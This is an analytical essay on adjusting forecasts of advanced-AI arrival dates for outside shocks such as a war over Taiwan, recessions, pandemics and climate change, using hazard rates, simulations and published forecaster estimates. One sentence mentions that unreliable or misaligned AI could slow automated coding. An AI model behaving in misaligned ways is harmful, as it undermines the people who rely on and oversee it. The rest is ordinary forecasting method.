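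The group's past revisions suggest that outside events have had little influence on its thinking. It has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians from 2018 to January 2026, and it never gives a war, pandemic or recession as a reason for a revision. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, during the pandemic. That forty-year change in his view of the technology is far larger than any delay the pandemic could plausibly have caused.

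Outside shocks also get little attention in the debate over the new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent and says that collective action to limit AI would lengthen timelines. Mowshowitz tells readers to prepare both for very fast progress in 2027 and for slower progress, since many things could affect the speed. The advice is sensible for anyone worried about a war or a recession, although Mowshowitz doesn't mention either.

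In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects on technical grounds. Tadepalli argues that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and does not address whether AI that excels at research would soon surpass experts in every other field. Tadepalli also thinks growth in experimental compute is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, a shock to chip supplies would slow progress more than METR's emphasis on AI assistance suggests, because it would remove one cause of the recent speed-up.

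### Epoch AI, Metaculus, expert panels and surveys

Other forecasts treat outside shocks in quite different ways, often without drawing attention to it.

Epoch AI usually analyzes trends and shocks separately. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined electricity, chip production, training data and the time signals take to travel between chips, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. This estimate describes what the known limits allow and is not lowered to account for the risk of a war or a financial crisis. Epoch AI's analysis of the war with Iran traced the effects of that one shock but did not produce a new date for advanced AI.

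On Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, users predict when someone will announce the first general AI system that passes a list of tests. Their forecasts aren't conditional on peace or prosperity, so a war that delayed the announcement would count against anyone who had predicted an early date. The community's forecast should therefore, in principle, include every outside shock, but nobody can see how much weight the forecasters gave to such events, or whether they considered them at all.

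The same is true of most questions put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to regularly survey more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. LEAP asks about measurable outcomes, such as the share of American electricity that will go to AI in 2030. A recession would lower that share if it stopped data-centre construction, so a careful panellist should allow for one. The institute could measure this allowance by asking each question twice, once as it stands and once assuming no major war or financial crisis, and comparing the answers.

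The largest survey of AI researchers excludes major disruptions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Recent progress has made that date look late, but the wording still matters for comparisons. If a Metaculus forecast for a similar milestone were a year later, the two groups might agree about the technology and differ only because the Metaculus question included wars.

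"Major" is also open to interpretation. Most researchers would probably exclude a nuclear war, but some might exclude a deep recession and others might treat it as a normal part of the next twenty years. Even with this unusually clear condition, we can't fully tell which events the answers account for.

### Using general forecasts of catastrophe

A forecaster who wants to add the missing shocks can start from existing estimates made for other purposes. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments, published a broad set in October 2024. Seven members estimated the chance that various disasters would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The table gives some of their figures, converted to shorter periods assuming a constant hazard rate.

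| Disaster | Chance within 10 years | Chance per year | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Third World War | 12% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Volcanic eruption | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Financial crisis | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.2% |

A war rate of 2.6 per cent a year implies a 41 per cent chance of at least one war over twenty years, almost the same as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40 per cent for severe war. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because a war can kill a million people without affecting the chip industry.

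The number of deaths is a poor guide to how much a disaster would slow AI. A long blockade of Taiwan might kill few people but stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips. Covid-19 killed well over a million people a year while investment in computing boomed. Samotsvety's historical rate for pandemics includes Covid-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenza outbreaks of 1957 and 1968. None of these would be likely to delay AI much today, so most of the 22 per cent refers to events that an AI forecaster could almost ignore.

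The figure for financial crises, by contrast, is too low, because economic trouble rarely kills a million people directly. One member put the chance of a financial crisis, whatever its death toll, at 15 per cent, about 25 times the published figure and much closer to what an AI forecaster needs.

The categories also overlap, so adding up the rows would exaggerate the total risk. A biological weapon used in a world war would count under both headings, and a world war also counts as a war.

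Some of the estimated risk of war comes from AI itself. One member of the group put the chance of a very deadly war at about 60 per cent if superintelligence arrives within ten years and 25 per cent if it doesn't, and thought superintelligence 40 per cent likely. That implies an overall chance of war of 39 per cent, close to the highest of the five answers listed. Replacing that highest answer with 25 per cent lowers the group's average from about 25 to 22 per cent. A forecaster who used the higher figure to predict a later arrival for AI would partly be counting wars that AI had caused.

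The average of 25 per cent differs slightly from the 23 per cent in Samotsvety's summary table. For a third world war, the summary gives 12 per cent and the detailed discussion gives 15. These discrepancies are small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters, whose listed answers for a world war range from 10 to 40 per cent. Only four people answered that question and only three answered the one about climate change, so a single unusual answer can change the result a lot.

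## How to put an outside shock into a forecast

A forecaster can combine the likelihood of a shock with the delay it would cause in five steps:

1. Start from a conditional forecast and write down what it assumes.
2. List the outside shocks that it leaves out.
3. Give each one a hazard rate and a range of delays, including zero.
4. Combine the shocks with the original forecast.
5. Report the dates both with and without them.

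### Turning published odds into a hazard rate

Most published odds cover several years. If an event has a chance P of happening within T years and its hazard rate h is constant, then:

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected many such odds for Taiwan. In July 2021, six superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median chance of 14 per cent that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. This implies a hazard rate of 3 per cent a year. The figure is only a starting point, because a conflict could kill 100 people without stopping any chip factories.

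Odds for several dates also show how the hazard changes over time. In May 2023, Metaculus users put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 5 per cent by 2025, 29 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2035. If no invasion had happened by 2025, the chance of none by 2030 was 71/95, or 75 per cent, which implies a hazard of 5.8 per cent a year. The same calculation gives 3.4 per cent a year from 2030 to 2035. Spreading the 40 per cent evenly over the whole period would give about 4.4 per cent a year, which is too low a rate to use for a milestone due in 2028.

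### Whether the shock or the milestone comes first

Suppose the milestone also has a constant chance of arriving, at a rate of *a* per year. Its median date is then ln 2 / *a* years away, and its average date is 1/*a* years away.

The chance that the shock happens in a short interval dt around time t is h · e^(−ht) · dt. The chance that the milestone has not yet arrived by then is e^(−at). If the two are independent, multiplying these and adding up over all possible times gives the chance that the shock comes first:

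∫ h · e^(−ht) · e^(−at) dt = h / (h + a)

Sigman (2016), in *Review of the exponential distribution*, gives the full proof. The table applies the formula to a shock that has a hazard rate of 3 per cent a year and delays everything unfinished by five years. Five years is at the long end of the estimates for a war over Taiwan.

| | Near milestone (a = 0.2) | Distant milestone (a = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
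| Median without the shock | 3.5 years | 17.3 years |
| Chance that the shock comes first | 13% | 43% |
| Average delay | 0.65 years | 2.1 years |
| Change in the median | 3 months later | 2.1 years later |
| Change in the 90% date | From 11.5 to 13.4 years | From 57.6 to 61.8 years |

For the near milestone, there is an 87 per cent chance of no delay and a 13 per cent chance of a five-year delay, so the average delay of 0.65 years doesn't describe any possible future. The median moves by only three months because few shocks come early enough to push the milestone past the original median date. The 90 per cent date moves by almost two years, since the chance of a shock within eleven and a half years is 29 per cent. For the distant milestone, a shock within the first 57 years is so likely that the 90 per cent date moves by more than four of the possible five years.

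The hazard rates of independent shocks add up. If war has a rate of 3 per cent and a financial crisis has a rate of 4 per cent, their combined rate is 7 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them comes before the near milestone is 0.07/0.27, or 26 per cent.

Sigman also shows that if the shock comes first, the average wait for it is 1/(h + a) years. This is 4.3 years for the near milestone and 14.3 for the distant one, so a forecaster who expects the milestone to be distant needs to know how much damage a war would do around 2041. By then, compute may be growing more slowly and Taiwan may make a smaller share of the world's chips.

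The formula counts only the first shock of each kind. The average number of shocks before the original milestone date is h/a, which is 0.15 for the near milestone and 0.75 for the distant one. If each shock added five years, the average delay would rise to about nine months for the near milestone and 3.75 years for the distant one.

### Forecasts with a different shape

A constant rate makes the arithmetic easy but describes most AI forecasts poorly. It implies that the milestone is more likely to arrive this year than in any later year, whereas most forecasters expect the chance to rise for a while as models improve. It also implies that if three and a half years pass without the milestone, the median arrival date will still be three and a half years away.

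The shape of the distribution makes a modest difference. If the near milestone were certain to arrive in exactly three and a half years, the chance of a shock before it would be 10 per cent instead of 13. The constant rate gives a higher figure because it allows some chance that the milestone takes decades to arrive, which leaves more time for a shock.

For a forecast of any shape, a forecaster can use a short simulation:

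1. Draw a milestone date at random from the conditional forecast.
2. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and let the shock happen after −ln(U)/h years.
3. If the shock comes before the milestone, draw a delay from its range and add it.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the resulting dates.

The middle date is the new median, and nine tenths of the dates fall before the new 90 per cent date. A simulation also makes it easy to use a hazard that changes from year to year, or a delay that depends on when the shock happens.

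Uncertainty about the hazard slightly lowers the chance that the shock comes before the milestone. If the hazard is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, that chance is 38 per cent for the distant milestone, compared with 43 per cent if the hazard is known to be 3 per cent. For the near milestone, the chance is 12 per cent instead of 13 per cent.

### Slow trends change the pace

Falling birth rates and gradual warming are already happening, so a hazard rate makes little sense for them. They reduce the growth of an input, such as researchers or money, and so slow progress every year. If a trend cuts the normal pace by a fraction δ, a milestone that was T years away takes T/(1 − δ) years.

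If the research workforce grows one percentage point a year more slowly than expected and compute grows fivefold a year, δ is 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, as found earlier with the model by Whitfill and colleagues. If compute instead grows 1.25-fold a year and the workforce would otherwise have grown by 3 per cent, δ is between 0.8 and 2 per cent.

A slow trend changes a instead of h in the formula for the chance of a shock. With δ at 2 per cent, the distant milestone's rate falls from 0.04 to 0.0392, and the average wait for it rises from 25 to 25.5 years. The longer wait leaves more time for sudden shocks, but the chance that one comes first rises by only half a percentage point. The forecaster should therefore adjust for slow trends before adding sudden shocks.

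Climate change needs both treatments: a slower pace for gradual warming and a hazard rate for sudden disasters.

### Shocks that the trend already includes

The trend that Whitfill and colleagues extrapolate runs from 2019 to 2025, so it covers the pandemic, the chip shortage and the invasion of Ukraine. If these events slowed AI, the measured trend already reflects the delay. Suppose they delayed progress by three months over those six years. A milestone that looks four years away on this trend would then be two months closer without such events. Adding another two months for future events of the same kind would count that delay twice.

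The trend is based on years with no war over Taiwan and no depression, so it doesn't include their effects. A forecaster should therefore add the full effect of rare shocks like these, but add common shocks only if they become more frequent or more damaging than they were in those years.

Forecasting models can contain adjustments too. In the AI Futures Project's model, compute and human labour already grow more slowly in later years, so anyone adding a shrinking workforce should first check how much slowing the model contains. Halstead made a similar check in the group's August update. Unreliable or misaligned AI could hold back automated coding, but such problems have already reduced the measured benefit of AI to programmers, so the trend should already account for them, Lifland and colleagues report.

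OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, advises forecasters to adjust a statistical forecast only for important information that the model lacks. It adds that large adjustments tend to improve accuracy, while small ones tend to reduce it. It also advises forecasters to document and justify each adjustment, partly because this discourages unnecessary ones.

### Linked shocks

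Suppose a war and a financial crisis each have a 20 per cent chance of happening before a milestone, and each would delay it by two years. The table shows how the result depends on the link between the two events.

| How the shocks are linked | Chance of no delay | Chance of two years | Chance of four years | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, delays add up | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.8 years |
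| Always together, delays add up | 80% | None | 20% | 0.8 years |
| Always together, delays overlap | 80% | 20% | None | 0.4 years |

Treating linked shocks as independent can therefore hide a large risk of a very long delay, or double the average. For a war over Taiwan and the recession it would cause, the bottom row is closer to the truth.

The simplest remedy is to give each combination of shocks its own hazard rate. Suppose wars occur at a rate of 3 per cent a year and always bring a financial crisis, while crises with other causes occur at 4 per cent a year. The total rate of crises is 7 per cent a year, but the forecaster enters only two events, a war with its crisis at 3 per cent and a separate crisis at 4 per cent.

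Forecasters can also use conditional probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. They recommend that, for factors so closely linked that they amount to one, forecasters keep the probability of the least likely one and set the rest to 100 per cent.

### Delays that shrink, vanish or reverse

Some shocks might speed AI up. A war between China and Taiwan could do so through military research spending, though the loss of chips could slow AI down. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a very small play-money market, put the chance of a speed-up at 18 per cent. If a war had an 18 per cent chance of bringing AI forward by one year and an 82 per cent chance of delaying it by three, the average delay would be about 2.3 years instead of three.

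Small events can occasionally cause very long delays. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that the mild American recession of 1969 may have set back travel to other planets by decades, because Congress cut the budget for missions to follow Apollo. This is speculative, and AI does not depend on one government's budget as space travel did. Still, the possibility is a reason to use a range of delays with a long upper end instead of a single number.

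Forecasters also tend to overlook how people adapt. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in October that closing the Strait of Hormuz would by itself have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). But Gulf producers sent oil by other routes, producers elsewhere pumped more, and buyers drew on stockpiles. The loss shrank to about 0.3 points, so a forecast based only on the missing oil would have overstated it about threefold.

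Catching up later can shorten a delay further. In the earlier example of a two-year cut in AI investment, the six-month delay is right for a milestone due at the end of the crisis. If investment then returns to plan, a milestone due several years later would be delayed by much less.

### Wars over AI, and good news

If a forecaster puts the hazard of war at 4 per cent a year and attributes a quarter of it to countries that might attack to stop a rival's AI, the hazard from outside causes is 3 per cent. Using 4 per cent instead raises the chance of a war before the near milestone from 13 to 17 per cent. It also makes the reasoning circular, because the extra risk depends on how close advanced AI is. Wars over AI belong in a separate entry of an all-things-considered forecast, alongside regulation and pauses, with a hazard that rises as AI improves.

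A list of shocks usually contains bad news, so a forecaster who adjusts only for those shocks will tend to predict dates that are too late. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis that delays AI by six months, and an equal chance that a government programme doubles research compute and brings AI forward by five months. Counting only the crisis makes the average forecast date more than a month later, while counting both makes it less than a week later.

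The IMF's forecasts for 2026 show how much good news can matter. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) predicted world growth of 3.1 per cent if the disruption from the war with Iran faded by the middle of the year, and 2.5 per cent if energy prices rose by more and for longer. The Strait of Hormuz was still closed in October, yet the IMF's forecast for the year was again 3.1 per cent. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the AI boom had helped to offset the damage from expensive oil and gas. A forecaster who had switched to 2.5 per cent because the strait stayed closed would probably have been too pessimistic.

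Forecasters often show the opposite bias when they hope for a particular result. OTexts describes a committee of officials and industry experts that adjusted statistical forecasts of Australian tourism. Its published forecasts were persistently too optimistic, and the chapter raises the possibility that the members had confused forecasts with targets.

### An illustrative set of weights

The next table applies the method to six drivers and treats climate and population partly or wholly as slow trends. The near and distant milestones have the same rates as before, so they are on average 5 and 25 years away. Entries marked (J) are judgements, and the rest come from historical frequencies, published estimates or the delay rule. The last two columns give each driver's weight, which is the average delay it adds.

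| Driver | Chance per year | Chance before near / distant milestone | Delay if it happens | Weight, near | Weight, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population: research workforce grows 1 point a year more slowly (J) | Continuous | – | – | 2 to 5 days | 3 to 6 months |
| Climate: gradual warming | Continuous | – | – | 1 to 2 days | 1 month |
| Climate: weather cuts AI chip supply by a third for six months | 2% (J) | 9% / 33% | 2 months | 6 days | 3 weeks |
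| Recession: AI investment 40% below plan for two years | 4% (J) | 17% / 50% | 6 months near, 8 months distant | 1 month | 4 months |
| Pandemic as deadly as the Spanish flu | 1% | 5% / 20% | 6 months (J) | 9 days | 5 weeks |
| Distant war that disrupts supplies | 30% | 60% / 88% | 2 weeks (J) | 8 days | 12 days |
| War or long blockade over Taiwan | 3% (J) | 13% / 43% | 2 years (J) | 3 months | 10 months |

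The rate for distant wars is based on two in seven years, in Ukraine and Iran. The rate for recessions is much lower than the usual one in six years because few recessions cut investment this deeply. The two-year delay for Taiwan is an average across short blockades, which might cause a delay of a few months, and invasions, which would cause a delay of two to three years or more.

The weighted delays add up to about five months for the near milestone and a little under two years for the distant one. These totals hold even if the shocks are linked, but they are somewhat too high if the delays overlap. The total delay is 7 to 8 per cent of the average wait in both cases, because a wait five times as long includes roughly five times as many shocks.

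A war over Taiwan accounts for more than half of the near total and almost half of the distant total. It is also the entry that relies most on judgement. Raising its assumed delay from two years to five would add about five months to the near total and fifteen to the distant total. Narrowing down this delay would improve the forecasts more than better estimates of all the climate effects.

Allowing for repeated shocks matters most for common events. On average, one severe funding crisis would occur before the distant milestone, so the weight of these crises doubles to eight months if each causes a lasting delay. Distant wars would happen seven or eight times, and their weight would rise from 12 days to more than three months. But a trend fitted to recent years already includes some of these wars, so most forecasters should add little or nothing for them.

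The textbook advises against small adjustments, so a forecaster who expects advanced AI soon could use only the Taiwan and recession rows. One who expects it much later could reasonably add the workforce and perhaps a pandemic.

### Reporting both versions

Using the five-year shock from the first example, a forecaster could publish this forecast for the near milestone: "If there is no war over Taiwan, I give a 50 per cent chance of reaching the milestone by May 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by June 2038. With a 3 per cent annual chance of a war that causes a five-year delay, those dates become August 2030 and May 2040." A reader who thinks war is twice as likely can then recalculate the second pair of dates.

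The IMF's April forecast is a good example to follow. The IMF called its main figure a "reference forecast" to show that it assumed a short war. It also gave figures for two worse cases, and reported that it would have predicted growth of 3.4 per cent without the war, so readers could separate the war's effect from the IMF's other changes.

Published AI forecasts rarely include outside shocks. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a model may leave them out, but argues that forecasters should clearly flag the omission and give their odds if the risk is significant. It also calls for separate forecasts of AI progress during a war.

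Readers who would act differently after a shock need a conditional forecast for each case. A company that buys chips, for example, needs one plan for peace and another for a five-year shortage, so an average delay of eight months is of little use to it. Conditional forecasts also help governments that are deciding whether to slow AI down, and they are better for testing a forecasting model, because a war would otherwise hide the model's own errors.

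The all-things-considered date is better for people who must commit now and cannot easily change course, such as a student choosing a ten-year training program.

### Signs that should change the numbers

A sign is useful if it could plausibly appear and would then change the forecast a lot. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a way to find such signs. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about questions whose answers would significantly change their views on AI risk, then estimated how informative each of the resulting 75 questions would be.

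For example, Metaculus users put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 10 per cent if China disavows force and 41 per cent if it does not. If the chance of a disavowal is 5 per cent, the overall chance of invasion is 39 per cent. A disavowal would lower that by 29 percentage points, while the much more likely outcome, no disavowal, would raise it by less than two. Only 19 people made these forecasts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

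Taiwan's presidential election in 2028 is a better sign because either result is plausible. The Straits Times reports that American officials are worried about another win for the governing Democratic Progressive Party, especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected. The party made large gains in the recent local elections but failed to unseat opposition incumbents in key cities (Ha, 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*). Suppose the annual hazard after 2028 is 5 per cent if the party wins and 2 per cent if it loses. If the local results raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, the expected hazard rises from 3.5 to 3.8 per cent, which is too little to justify a new forecast.

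Official reassurance deserves even less weight. In October a senior American diplomat, Michael DeSombre, said that investors were overestimating the chance of a conflict by next year, according to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026). He may be right, but a diplomat has good reason to calm investors whatever the risk. TSMC's share price is more informative, because investors lose money if they misjudge the danger. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who noted in 2023 that the shares cost about 13 times annual profits, argued that this ruled out only an invasion that was both very likely and very soon.

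For a recession, the next date to watch is March 2027, when the IMF assumes that the Strait of Hormuz will reopen. The IMF has warned, according to Xinhua, that oil stocks are falling towards levels at which prices could jump. If the strait stayed closed and a forecaster doubled the chance of a severe funding crisis in 2027 from 4 to 8 per cent, the average delay would grow by about a week. A halt in lending to data-centre builders would be a much stronger reason to revise the forecast.

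News about AI changes the weights too. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median date for an Automated Coder had moved from about three and a half years away to just over two. If the hazard of a war over Taiwan stayed at 3 per cent a year, the chance of one before the median date fell from 10 to 6 per cent.
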